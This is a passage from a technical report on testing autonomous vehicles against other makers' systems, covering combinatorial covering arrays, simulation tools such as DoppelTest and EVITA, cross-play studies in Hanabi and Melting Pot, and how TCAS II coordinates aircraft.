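A panel with 34 on/off switches has $2^{34}$, or about 17 billion, possible settings. According to Kuhn and colleagues, 33 tests cover every combination of settings for any three switches, and 85 tests do so for any four. So few tests are enough because each one sets all 34 switches, and therefore covers one combination for each of the 5,984 groups of three switches and each of the 46,376 groups of four.

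For $n$ parameters with $v$ values each, the number of tests grows roughly as $v^t \log n$. The $v^t$ is there because any $t$ parameters have $v^t$ combinations of values and one test contains only one of them. The logarithm comes from imagining $N$ tests filled in at random. Each test misses a given combination with probability $1 - 1/v^t$, so the average number of combinations that all $N$ tests miss is

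$$\binom{n}{t}\,v^t\left(1-\frac{1}{v^t}\right)^N.$$

Once this average falls below one, some set of $N$ tests must miss nothing. That happens at about

$$N \approx v^t \ln\!\left[\binom{n}{t} v^t\right],$$

and the logarithm is at most $t \ln(nv)$. For three-way combinations of the 34 switches, the average drops below one at 81 tests. A good generator manages with 33.

The number of tests therefore grows much faster with the number of values per parameter than with the number of parameters. Doubling the number of switches raises it from 81 to 97, but giving each of the 34 switches four positions instead of two raises it to about 820. For this reason the guide advises using no more than eight to ten values per parameter.

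For ten parameters with four values each, the guide's generator produces a covering array of 151 tests that includes every three-way combination. The same number of random tests covers about 90% of these combinations, so the array's main advantage is that it covers the remaining 10%. Covering them all at random takes more than 900 tests.

### The few-parameter finding

In 1999, NIST began studying how many parameters it takes to trigger a failure. The table gives Kuhn and colleagues' figures for the percentage of failures that depended on at most the number of parameters shown.

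| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security software | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| Aircraft collision-avoidance software | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |

Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software, while the other errors arose naturally. *How Can We Provide Assured Autonomy?* (Kuhn, 2024) adds more databases and servers and says that nobody has seen a failure that involved more than six variables. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) claims that the method can detect nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with 20 to 700 times fewer tests.

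Failures tend to involve few parameters, but no theorem guarantees it. A programmer can write a line of code that fails only when seven conditions hold, and a complete six-way array might never trigger it. The guide calls the data "not conclusive" and suggests that the pattern arises because decisions in code also tend to depend on few variables. Of 7,685 branching conditions in avionics software, 74% depended on a single variable and 99.3% on four or fewer, but one depended on 19.

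The records also contain only failures that somebody noticed and traced to a cause, and people are least likely to trace a failure that needs ten things to coincide. Testing and use remove the simple failures first, so a mature product may need a higher t than a new one. None of the systems in the table is a driving system, let alone two driving systems reacting to each other.

NIST's *Autonomous Systems* nevertheless applies the finding to self-driving cars and says that testing all five-way to seven-way combinations can provide high assurance. Its example of a rare combination is a fatal crash that involved four factors: a white truck, a bright sky behind it, and the truck's height and angle. The crash fits the pattern, but someone counted the factors afterwards, and a different investigator might also have listed the car's speed or the driver's inattention.

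### Five developers in four places

Combinatorial testing is particularly well suited to checking which developers' vehicles meet, because a developer's name is already a discrete value. Suppose the narrow street holds four autonomous vehicles, two facing each other and one behind each. With five developers, there are $5^4 = 625$ ways to fill the four places. Covering every combination of developers in each pair of places takes only 25 tests, and doing the same for each set of three places takes 125.

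To construct the 25 tests, the tester numbers the developers 0 to 4 and fills the first two places in every possible way. The third place gets the sum of the first two numbers, and the fourth gets the first number plus twice the second. If a result is above 4, the tester subtracts 5 until it is 4 or less. For example, if developers 2 and 4 are in the first two places, developer 1 is in the third and developer 0 is in the fourth. Any two entries determine the other two, so no two tests have the same pair in the same places. The 25 tests therefore cover all 25 possible pairs for any two places. For three-way coverage, the tester fills three places in every possible way and puts their sum, reduced in the same way, in the fourth.

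Such perfect arrangements don't always exist. With six developers, two-way coverage would ideally take 36 tests, but mathematicians have shown that the minimum is 37. Replacing the five developers with all 40 systems from the earlier count of pairings gives a two-way array of 1,600 tests and a three-way array of 64,000, out of 2.56 million possible assignments.

These tests vary only which developers' vehicles are present. Each assignment is run at one set of speeds, on one layout of parked cars, with the vehicles arriving in one order. A complete array of developers can therefore miss a jam that occurs only when the third vehicle arrives two seconds after the first.

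The tester can add those things as parameters. If each of the four vehicles has a starting speed, a position and an arrival time as well as a developer, there are 16 parameters. With five values each, they make about 150 billion combinations. By the formula above, covering every three-way combination takes at most about 1,400 tests. But specifying two developers uses up two of the three parameters in a combination. The array will include Waymo facing Zoox with the Waymo at its highest speed, but it won't necessarily include the same pair with both cars at their highest speeds, because that is a four-way combination. Adding an arrival time makes it five-way, and five-way coverage takes at least 3,125 tests and possibly tens of thousands.

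### Measuring what existing tests covered

Developers of autonomous vehicles already have large collections of tests, and an assessor may want to know what those cover. The usual coverage measure for the most critical aviation software requires tests to show that every condition in the code can change a decision by itself. An assessor learns little about a neural network from this measure, because the same arithmetic runs for every camera image and the network's behaviour depends on numbers it learned in training. Some researchers instead count how many artificial neurons the tests activate, but NIST says it is far from clear that this count has much to do with safety.

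NIST proposes measuring the inputs instead. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, define combination coverage as the share of all possible t-way combinations that occur in at least one test. Their small example has four tests and four yes/no parameters. In traffic terms, the tests could be:

| Test | Light | Road | Van behind | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
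| 1 | day | dry | no | human |
| 2 | day | wet | yes | human |
| 3 | night | dry | no | autonomous |
| 4 | day | wet | yes | autonomous |

The six pairs of parameters have four combinations each, for a total of 24, and the tests cover 19 of them (79%). An assessor can give the developer a list of the five missing combinations: night with a wet road, night with a van, night with a human partner, a dry road with a van, and a wet road without a van.

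Experienced engineers also miss combinations when they design tests. In one case that Kuhn and colleagues describe, engineers used their judgement to design nearly 7,500 tests for a NASA spacecraft and still missed some two-way combinations. At Bombardier Transportation, a train manufacturer, manually written tests covered on average 78.6% of two-way combinations, 57% of three-way combinations and 13% of six-way combinations.

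Coverage difference compares two collections. If $T$ is the set of combinations in the tests and $R$ the set recorded on the road, the share of road combinations that no test contained is

$$\frac{|R \setminus T|}{|R|}.$$

Kuhn illustrates this with software that looks for aircraft in satellite images. A model trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but one trained on only 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. He divided 12 image features into three bins each and compared two-way combinations. Of the combinations in the northern images, 12% never occurred in the southern ones, while only 2% of those in the southern images were missing from the northern ones. That would explain the result, but the explanation came after the fact and rests on one pair of data sets, and Kuhn says much more work is needed.

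For encounters, the measure could flag a new partner early if the road records include the other car's developer, because every combination involving a new developer would count as untested from that developer's first day on the road. Without that information, the difference may be zero even if every partner is new.

### Trials on emergency-braking systems

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of automatic emergency braking using covering arrays, random tests and a genetic algorithm, which breeds new tests from those that came closest to a crash. They simulated scenes with up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, and distinguished five types of crash by what the car hit and how. The figures for the random tests and the genetic algorithm are averages over ten sets of tests.

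| Method | Tests per set | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types per set | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way array | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |
| Search | about 1,000 | 198 | 2 to 5 | 397 | 3 to 4 |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2 to 4 | 34 | 3 to 4 |

The search found by far the most crashes per test, but they were often of the same kind. The two-way array found about as many crashes as random testing on the first system and twice as many on the second. Its advantage was the variety of crashes it found, which on the second system included a frontal collision with the second pedestrian that ten random sets and ten search sets all missed.

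The three-way array found every type, but with 22 times as many tests, so its size alone may explain some of its success. Size seems to fully explain the result for collisions with the vehicle in front on the first system, where the array found two in 21,418 tests and the random sets found one in 9,780, practically the same rate. Size does not explain the result for frontal collisions with the second pedestrian on the second system. The array found 286, and at that rate the random tests should have found about 130, but they found none.

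The braking trials tested systems reacting to simulated traffic, not two policies negotiating, and nobody checked the simulator against real roads. Sorokin (2024) reported that two widely used search methods covered the failure-revealing inputs of an automated parking system no better than random search. That result is consistent with the clustering in the braking trials, although the study didn't include covering arrays.

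### Where complete coverage falls short

Covering arrays vary only the parameters that someone lists. A tester who leaves out the van behind car B will never see the three-way jam, however high t is. Klück and colleagues left roads and junctions out of their model and acknowledge that their results may not carry over once these are included. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes using combinatorial testing to generate road layouts, because randomly chosen routes are unlikely to include enough roundabouts. But no procedure produces a complete list of parameters. Few testers would have thought to include a car whose front looks like its back before Zoox built one.

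Coarse bins cause a similar problem with parameters that are on the list. The method assumes that every value in a bin has the same effect as the one tested. In ordinary software, the specification often shows where to divide the values. For example, if a cash machine must refuse withdrawals above $300, the tester tries $299, $300 and $301. No document gives the distance at which a learned policy switches from creeping forward to backing up, and a competitor's policy is even harder to divide correctly. Finer bins would help, but going from five values to ten makes a three-way array about eight times as large.

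NIST also has a version of the method for testing the order of events. A sequence covering array is a set of tests that includes every ordering of any t events, with other events allowed in between. Ten devices can be connected to a computer in 3.6 million orders, but Kuhn and colleagues need only 14 tests to include every ordering of any three. These tests can be run because a person connects the devices and can follow the listed order. In an encounter, the tester can decide when a pedestrian steps out or a third car arrives, but the two cars' policies determine which one creeps forward and which one reverses. In the table of the one-lane jam, a tester would have chosen only the start, not the eight steps that follow. Forcing one car to follow a prescribed sequence would make it a scripted partner again.

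Crashes are easy to judge as failures, but almost every other outcome is hard to judge, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Klück and colleagues used time-to-collision, the time until two objects touch if both keep their course and speed. The one-lane jam would pass by that measure. Even with a limit on waiting time, a car that clears the road by mounting the pavement would pass, and one that always forces the other to retreat might too. People can't watch each of thousands of generated tests and decide which car should have yielded.

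A single run may also give the wrong result. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites studies in which the same driving test ended differently when repeated, even in the same simulator. If a dangerous combination leads to failure 30% of the time, one run has a 70% chance of missing it. It takes nine runs to bring that chance below 5%, so the developers' 125 tests become 1,125 runs.

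The few-parameter finding is less reliable for learned components because it comes from conventional software, in which a fault usually depends on a handful of explicit conditions. A neural network combines thousands of pixel values at once, and "dusk, wet road, white truck" describes an enormous number of different images, some of which the network may misread and others not. Klück and colleagues say that the value of t needed for driving functions remains an open question. In their first system, one type of crash appeared only when they went from two-way to three-way coverage. The guide's rule of thumb is to keep raising t until no new failures appear. If four-way coverage again multiplied the number of tests by 22, it would require about 470,000.

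### What a certifier may claim

If all 125 tests of five developers in four places end without contact or a long wait, a certifier may claim that every assignment of three developers to three places occurred at least once and that no test broke the stated rule. This claim applies only to the software versions tested and the simulator or track used.

To claim that no three-way failure exists, the certifier must further assume that failures depend only on the listed parameters, that each tested value represents its whole bin, that a dangerous combination fails every time it occurs, and that the rule detects the failure. Ruling out all failures also requires assuming that none needs more than three parameters. Kuhn likewise writes in *Combinatorial Testing* that five-way tests justify confidence if all failures involve five or fewer parameters. Nobody has established that limit for a single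 driving policy, and there is even less evidence for it when two policies meet in an encounter.

A clean result also doesn't measure how often the vehicles will fail in service. For 125 trials without a failure, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 2.4% on the failure rate, but only if the trials were a random sample of what happens on the road. They aren't, because a covering array deliberately includes rare combinations as often as common ones.

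The claim also goes out of date quickly. When one developer updates its software, every test that included the old version has to be run again, which is 73 or 74 of the 125 tests, depending on the developer's number. Adding a sixth developer creates 91 new three-way assignments for any three places, none of which the 125 tests cover.

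## Integration testing of separately built systems

Integration testing runs separately built systems together to check whether they work jointly. A covering array lists which developers' cars to test this way. Each car runs its own software, so testers don't have to predict how it will respond to the others. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) compares simulations with the same starting points and destinations. An autonomous car avoids a collision with a pre-programmed vehicle, but when autonomous software drives both vehicles, they collide because each changes course in reaction to the other.

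If the developers of cars A and B in the one-lane example had run their policies together, with a van in the scene, they would have seen the jam within eight steps. But each would have needed the other's software, or an accurate imitation of it, and a simulator that could run both policies at once. They would also have had to repeat the test after every update.

### Access to a competitor's software

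A developer can run any number of copies of its own system, but it can't simply download a rival's. Driving software is a trade secret, and a company that handed it over would also let a competitor search it for faults. Researchers also have few systems to choose from. Huai, Chen and colleagues, in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, wanted to test a production-grade system and found only one open-source candidate, Baidu's Apollo. They ruled out Autoware, a widely used alternative, as research-grade after speaking with its chief software architect.

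A neutral test house could test systems together without their makers having to reveal how they work. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) describes how independent testers may treat a ship's navigation system as a black box and judge only its behaviour. Car companies could likewise deliver sealed programs to a tester, who would run them against one another and report the outcomes. Company A would learn that its car gets stuck when it meets company B's, but not how B's car makes decisions. The companies would have to agree to take part or be legally required to. A military buyer could make joint trials a condition of purchase, but a city that hosts robotaxis without buying them has less leverage.

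Without the real program, a developer can train a stand-in on recordings of the rival's cars, but small errors add up quickly. A 30-second encounter has 300 steps of a tenth of a second. If the stand-in makes the same move as the real car at 99% of steps, and its errors are independent, it matches all 300 in only about 5% of encounters ($0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$). Many deviations will be harmless, but in a stand-off the outcome can depend on a single move. The recordings also cover only past situations, and the rival may have replaced its software since they were made.

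### A shared simulator, and a test for every release

Two driving programs may not run in the same simulator. Cavaleri and colleagues tested Apollo and FrenetiX, an open-source program that plans a car's path. Each was designed for its own simulator, so they had to write converters for maps and recordings to use the same test generators on both. Putting both systems in one scene, which they didn't do, would also have required a shared clock and a shared way of telling each car what is around it.

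When cars have different sensors, it is difficult to choose what input a simulator should give each one. It can generate artificial camera images for a Tesla and laser returns for a Waymo, or it can bypass perception and give every car a correct list of nearby objects. The list takes much less work to produce, but it hides any failure that starts with a perception error. If the Waymo in the Austin clip misidentified the front of the Zoox as its back, as one commenter guessed, a simulator that supplied the Zoox's true heading would not reproduce the jam.

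Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Huai and colleagues needed about 47 seconds to generate, run and analyse a scene with several copies of Apollo. In the earlier example of ten developers with four versions each, a new release creates 40 untested pairings, which one machine could test in about 11 days at 500 scenes per pairing. If all ten developers replaced a version in the same month, one machine would need about 98 days to test the 355 new pairings, so four machines could finish within the month. But even if all 500 scenes were drawn at random and none produced a failure, the rule of three would only put a pairing's failure rate below 0.6%.

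It is harder to get each release to the tester before it reaches the road. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that the European rules for marine equipment require manufacturers to consider design changes but don't explicitly demand new software tests. They expect frequent updates to autonomous ships and find it hard to predict how an update will affect a complex system's overall behaviour.

### DoppelTest: every car runs the same software

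Integration tests of cars have so far mostly avoided the access problem by using copies of one system. DoppelTest (Huai et al., 2023) puts two or more copies of Apollo in the same scene. Huai and colleagues did this because the scripted vehicle is at fault in many simulated collisions, and Apollo's developers learn nothing useful from those. If Apollo drives every vehicle, any collision between vehicles must be at least partly Apollo's fault.

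DoppelTest passes each copy's position, heading and speed directly to the other copies, replacing their perception software. A genetic algorithm evolves the scenes by varying the pedestrians, the traffic lights, and the cars' routes and departure times. It favours scenes in which road users come close to each other, cars make many different decisions, many paths cross and many violations occur.

In 240 hours of testing on a simulated street block in Sunnyvale, California, DoppelTest found 165 scenes with violations. In 42 of them, a scripted pedestrian walked into a slow-moving car that had the right of way. The researchers attributed the other 123 to eight kinds of bug in Apollo, and Baidu's developers accepted a fix for one. For comparison, the researchers spent another 240 hours testing random scenes with one Apollo among vehicles that moved at constant speed. The other vehicle was at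 fault in all 1,109 collisions in these scenes, and in 1,097 it hit the Apollo from behind.

Of the 123 violations, 83 were collisions. The other 40 probably didn't depend on a second vehicle. For example, Apollo often rolled slowly through stop signs. Some of the collisions, though, could hardly have happened with scripted traffic. In one, Apollo was driving all three cars involved. A green car had stopped in its lane, and a yellow car behind it moved into the oncoming lane to pass. The yellow car then detected an approaching red car and stopped on the centre line to let it through. The red car treated the yellow car as an obstacle and tried to go around it, but the green car was in the way, so the red car stopped too. Meanwhile, the green car set off. Once the red car was standing still, the yellow car steered back into its lane and hit the green car, which had reached 10 metres per second.

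Blame is easy to assign here because there is only one program to fix. If the yellow car had been a Waymo and the red one a Zoox, the crash would have shown only that at least one system had behaved badly, and each company could have blamed the other.

### EVITA: searching for varied interactions

DoppelTest rewards violations directly, so according to Cavaleri and colleagues it tends to find the same problems repeatedly. Their tool EVITA, published in July 2026, searches for varied interactions instead. It records an interaction when a car changes its planned path and something else in the scene probably caused the change.

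With Apollo, EVITA can read the reason from the planning software's own messages. FrenetiX gives no such reason and computes a new plan at every step, whether or not anything has changed, so EVITA compares each plan with the one before. Let $p_i(t)$ be the position that the plan made at step $i$ gives for the car at a later time $t$. The size of the change is

$$D = \sum_t \left\| p_{i-1}(t) - p_i(t) \right\|,$$

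with the sum taken over all the times that both plans cover. If $D$ exceeds a threshold and another vehicle is close enough to explain the change, EVITA counts an interaction. It will sometimes be wrong, because a car can change its plan for its own reasons while another happens to be nearby. The researchers checked a sample and judged the effect negligible.

EVITA then sorts the interactions into a grid by how far the end of the plan moved forwards or backwards and to the left or right. If a car brakes for a vehicle ahead, the end of its plan moves backwards. If it swerves left and speeds up, the end moves forwards and left. An empty cell means that no test has yet provoked that kind of reaction. A genetic algorithm searches for scenes with many interactions, a mix of types unlike that of earlier scenes, and few vehicles. Fewer vehicles make a failure easier to diagnose.

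Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest on six road networks modelled on real roads and repeated each experiment ten times. Five of the networks were highways or suburban roads, where the cars ran FrenetiX. EVITA found more interactions and more distinct types of collision than DoppelTest on all five, and more collisions in total on four. The sixth was the Sunnyvale block, where the cars ran Apollo. There EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, and DoppelTest found 30 collisions of 4 types. Cavaleri and colleagues don't say whether these numbers are totals over the ten repetitions. They define a type by the point of impact, the relative speed and the angle, which allow 968 combinations.

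The researchers conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit that conclusion, but the Apollo results don't. On the Sunnyvale block, DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions than EVITA but found fewer types of collision. Starting speeds don't seem to explain the difference either. DoppelTest's cars start from a standstill and EVITA's usually don't, but the researchers say EVITA's results held when its cars also started from a standstill.

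Neither tool would have flagged the one-lane jam. Both check for collisions and traffic offences, and DoppelTest also checks that Apollo finds a route, but neither treats it as a failure when a car never reaches its destination. They also end each scene after 20 or 30 simulated seconds, so they couldn't apply a 60-second limit on waiting.

A more serious limitation is that every experiment with either tool ran copies of a single driving system, either Apollo or FrenetiX. Cavaleri and colleagues list testing the interactions of different manufacturers' vehicles among their contributions, but none of their tests included such a pairing. Of the 820 pairings in the earlier example, their experiments correspond to the 40 in which a system meets itself. The results for those 40 are weak evidence about the other 780, and they could be misleading in either direction. Two copies may cooperate well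 because they expect the same things of each other, or they may jam, as two copies of car A would.

### Adaptive stress testing

Search methods can also take into account how likely a failure is. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm chooses disturbances step by step, such as sensor noise or a sudden move by another vehicle, to find the most probable sequence that ends in failure. Suppose one crash requires a single disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000, while another requires three independent disturbances with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 together. The search should report the first crash. Vasanthan and colleagues note that the method comes from work on cars and aircraft and that other researchers applied it to ships in 2024. The method needs a probability for each disturbance, which engineers can measure for sensor noise. With an unseen partner, however,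 the main disturbance is the partner's behaviour, and nobody knows how probable its moves are without the partner or a good model of it.

### Cross-play between learned policies

Researchers who train game-playing programs have measured how much worse a policy performs with a partner it didn't train with. They usually train a policy by self-play, in which it learns by playing every role in the game. This works very well for chess, where the aim is to beat the other player, but in cooperative games it tends to produce conventions that an unfamiliar partner can't interpret.

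To measure the problem, a tester trains several policies independently and pairs each with every other, a method known as cross-play. The scores form a matrix, with one row for each first player and one column for each second player. If $J(i,j)$ is the average score when policy $i$ plays with policy $j$, the averages for $S$ policies are

$$\text{self-play} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_i J(i,i), \qquad \text{cross-play} = \frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j).$$

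The diagonal of the matrix therefore shows how well each policy performs when paired with itself, and the other cells show how well it performs with policies it was not trained with. A large gap between the two averages means that the policies depend on conventions that only their training partners share.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers. A perfect game scores 25 points. The researchers trained 12 policies with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The policies scored 23.97 on average when paired with themselves, but 2.52 when paired with one another. One policy would hint at a certain colour to mean "discard your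 first card", while its partner understood the same hint as "play your second card".

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues explain their remedy with a simpler game. Two strangers must each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they both win its prize, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A policy trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and wins 1 point every time it plays with itself. But two policies trained separately have only a 1 in 9 chance of settling on the same lever, so they average 0.11 points together. If both instead choose the only lever with a different prize, they win 0.9 points every time.

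The nine levers are interchangeable, so renaming them changes nothing about the game. Other-play uses such renamings, called symmetries, during training. Self-play looks for policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ that maximise the joint score $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$, whereas other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[\,J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\,\right],$$

the average score over every renaming $\phi$ that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, the renamings are the 120 ways to shuffle the five colours. In each training game, every player gets its own shuffle, so what is blue to one player may be red to the other. "Blue means discard" no longer works as a code, and the policies have to find signals that survive the shuffling.

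One fleet of self-driving cars might learn that flashing headlights mean "I'm going first", while another learns that they mean "after you". Either meaning works within a fleet, but cars from different fleets will misinterpret each other's signals. Shuffling the meanings during training would push both fleets towards a rule that each car can work out from the situation, such as "the car nearer to a gap pulls in".

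The table shows the Hanabi scores with and without other-play. Hint training is an added exercise in which the policy predicts which of its own cards it can play. The last column gives the cross-play score without the worst of the 12 policies.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
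| With hint training | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

The last two columns also show how badly the worst policy did. With 12 policies there are 132 cells off the diagonal, and removing one policy leaves 110. For the second row, the 22 removed cells therefore averaged $(132 \times 15.32 - 110 \times 18.28)/22$, or about 0.5 points out of 25. The third row gives a similar figure. In each case, one training run in 12 produced a policy that almost completely failed with every other policy, although all 12 scored close to 24 when paired with themselves. Testing such a policy only with copies of itself would not have revealed the failure.

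Other-play also has limits. It requires someone to identify the symmetries in advance, which is easy for card colours but much harder for traffic. Policies can also invent codes that survive the shuffling. For example, one policy used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". The proof that other-play is the best choice also assumes that the partner uses it too. Hu and colleagues ask which training method the designers of different companies' cars should agree on, but this would require rival companies to be willing to agree.

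### Does cross-play predict how strangers will do?

In most cross-play experiments, one team trains all the policies with the same code and changes only the random seed. Systems built by two companies would differ far more. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by making 22 versions of an other-play program and training eight policies with each. The versions differed in details that a specification might leave open, such as the number of layers and the learning schedule. The team discarded 11 versions whose policies played too poorly with themselves. Among the rest, policies from the same version averaged 4.89 together and policies from different versions averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

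This supports using cross-play as an easier substitute for testing separately written programs together, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers used one cooperative game, one underlying learning algorithm and one training method, and they assumed that all parties had agreed on the method. Driving companies differ in sensors, training data and goals as well as in programming details.

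Scores drop much further when the partner was trained by a different method. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) introduced a method whose simplest form avoids conventions altogether. In three-player Hanabi, its policies scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 with one another, but only 13.10 with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate human players. Other-play policies scored 23.98, 17.36 and 12.18 in the same three tests.

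Real people were also a harder test. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board-game club to play one game with an other-play policy and one with a self-play policy. The self-play policy was one of the better ones, scoring 23.99 points in self-play and 20.99 in cross-play with policies that differed only in their starting point. With people, it averaged 9.15, while the other-play policy averaged 15.75. The cross-play partners were too similar to reveal this problem, so the score of nearly 21 would have been falsely reassuring.

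### Melting Pot and the Concordia contest

Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, evaluates policies with partners they never encountered in training. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) motivate it with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or the majority on the road. The suite has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios, each of which combines a familiar game with an unfamiliar group of players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) also assumes that the policies already know the game, so a low score points to a problem with unfamiliar partners rather than with the game.

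The tests vary the ratio of tested policies to unfamiliar players. In resident mode, the tested policies are the majority, as Waymos might be in a city where a competitor has just launched. In visitor mode, the unfamiliar players are the majority, and the tested policy has to adapt to how they behave. In universalisation mode, every player is a copy of the same policy.

Leibo and colleagues found several policies that did well in training but poorly with players they hadn't trained with. Some had been trained to maximise the whole group's reward. In a game where players gain most by cooperating but risk losing out if others don't, these policies had trained only with cooperators, and less cooperative players exploited them. In another game, based on chemical reactions, one method's policies did well except when every player was a copy of the same policy, because each had specialised during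 training and relied on others to do the remaining jobs.

Later work applied the same approach to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports on a 2024 contest in which language-model agents dealt with unfamiliar partners in written scenarios, including haggling, choosing a pub with friends and organising a strike. Contestants practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then ranked the agents on hidden ones. The five best went on to a cross-play round. Some agents negotiated moderately well but had serious trouble persuading others or enforcing norms.

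The contest is closer to a test between rival developers than most cross-play experiments are, since separate teams built the agents. But the teams wrote only the code around the language model, so the agents had more in common than rival companies' products might. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so the results are a poor guide to how well current ones would cooperate. The results also don't show how any of these agents would drive.

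### What a good score with unseen partners supports

Suppose a certifier keeps a hidden set of partners and a new car passes its tests with all of them. How well this result predicts the car's safety with the next partner depends first on the number of partners tested, not the number of encounters. If the certifier drew the partners at random from all those the car might meet, the calculation behind the rule of three applies, with partners in place of encounters. Passing with 50 partners puts the share of bad partners below about 6%. With five, the number of developers on Austin's streets, the bound is 45%. Running a million encounters with each of the five would tell the certifier much more about those five, but the bound for a sixth would still be 45%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 partners, far more than the number of companies that build driverless cars.

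Counting each pairing as a separate partner overstates the evidence. The Hanabi matrix has 132 cells off the diagonal but only 12 policies, and one bad policy spoils 22 of them. To avoid this, Wolski and colleagues use each policy in only one pairing per version when they estimate their margins of error.

The calculation also assumes that the partners are drawn at random, but nobody can sample software that doesn't exist yet. In practice, somebody chooses or builds the partners. In Melting Pot, a designer decides what a partner should do, such as cleaning a river only when others are cleaning it, and trains a policy to do so. The resulting set covers the kinds of behaviour the designers thought of. A car might do well with every careful, hesitant and aggressive driver in such a set and still jam when it meets a policy like car B's, which reverses whenever the other car moves forward.

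Even when a test set includes the right kinds of partner, the average score depends on their proportions. If a car gets through every encounter with partners that yield, but only 20% of encounters with partners that don't, it scores 92% on a set where nine of the ten partners yield. On a road where only half the partners yield, it would succeed 60% of the time. A certifier should therefore publish the score for each partner and give the most weight to the lowest.

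The score should also include the partner's outcome, because a car can do well by always forcing others to retreat. Leibo and colleagues record the strangers' rewards as a secondary measure for this reason. They suggest that a policy's effect on the strangers may indicate how it would affect people.

A hidden set also loses value with use. If a car fails with partner 17 and its developer keeps adjusting the software until it passes, partner 17 is no longer unseen. The certifier would then have to replace it with a partner that behaves differently, and the most realistic replacements are competitors' systems.

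## How aircraft collision avoidance is certified across makers

Airlines already rely on equipment that must work with products it was never tested against. Competing companies build their collision-avoidance units, and two units that have never been tested together may have less than half a minute to coordinate which aircraft climbs and which descends. Regulators approve each product against one detailed standard instead of testing it with every other product. Forty products therefore need 40 approvals, compared with the 820 pairings to test in the earlier example of 40 driving systems.

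Collision avoidance equipment is a last resort. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier layers of protection: planning, such as assigning eastbound and westbound flights to different altitudes, and instructions from air traffic controllers. Jet airliners now collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours, nearly a hundred times less often than in 1970. Collision avoidance equipment contributed to this drop, along with better radar, procedures and training.

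### How TCAS II picks a direction

The system in service is TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It sends radio queries, up to one a second, to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with their identity and altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time left before the aircraft meet. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds.

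TCAS II first announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep within a range of vertical speeds, but never to turn. According to the guide to version 7.1 from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the software predicts the outcome of a climb and of a descent. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, unless that means crossing the other aircraft's altitude and the opposite direction also gives enough separation. It then picks the gentlest advisory in the chosen direction that gives enough separation.

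The prediction assumes that the pilot reacts within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity to 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. Reaching that speed takes about three seconds, so an aircraft in level flight that receives a climb advisory $T$ seconds before the closest approach gains roughly

$$25\,(T - 6.6)\ \text{feet}.$$

With 24 seconds left, it gains about 435 feet. If the pilot takes ten seconds to react, it gains only 310.

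If both aircraft climb, they gain no separation. The first unit to identify the other as a threat chooses a direction and sends a message once a second that bars the other unit from using it. The second unit must take the opposite direction but sets the strength of its own advisory. Occasionally both units choose the same direction at the same moment, and the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Two identical TCAS units always have different addresses, so they don't get stuck the way two identical copies of car A did in the one-lane example.

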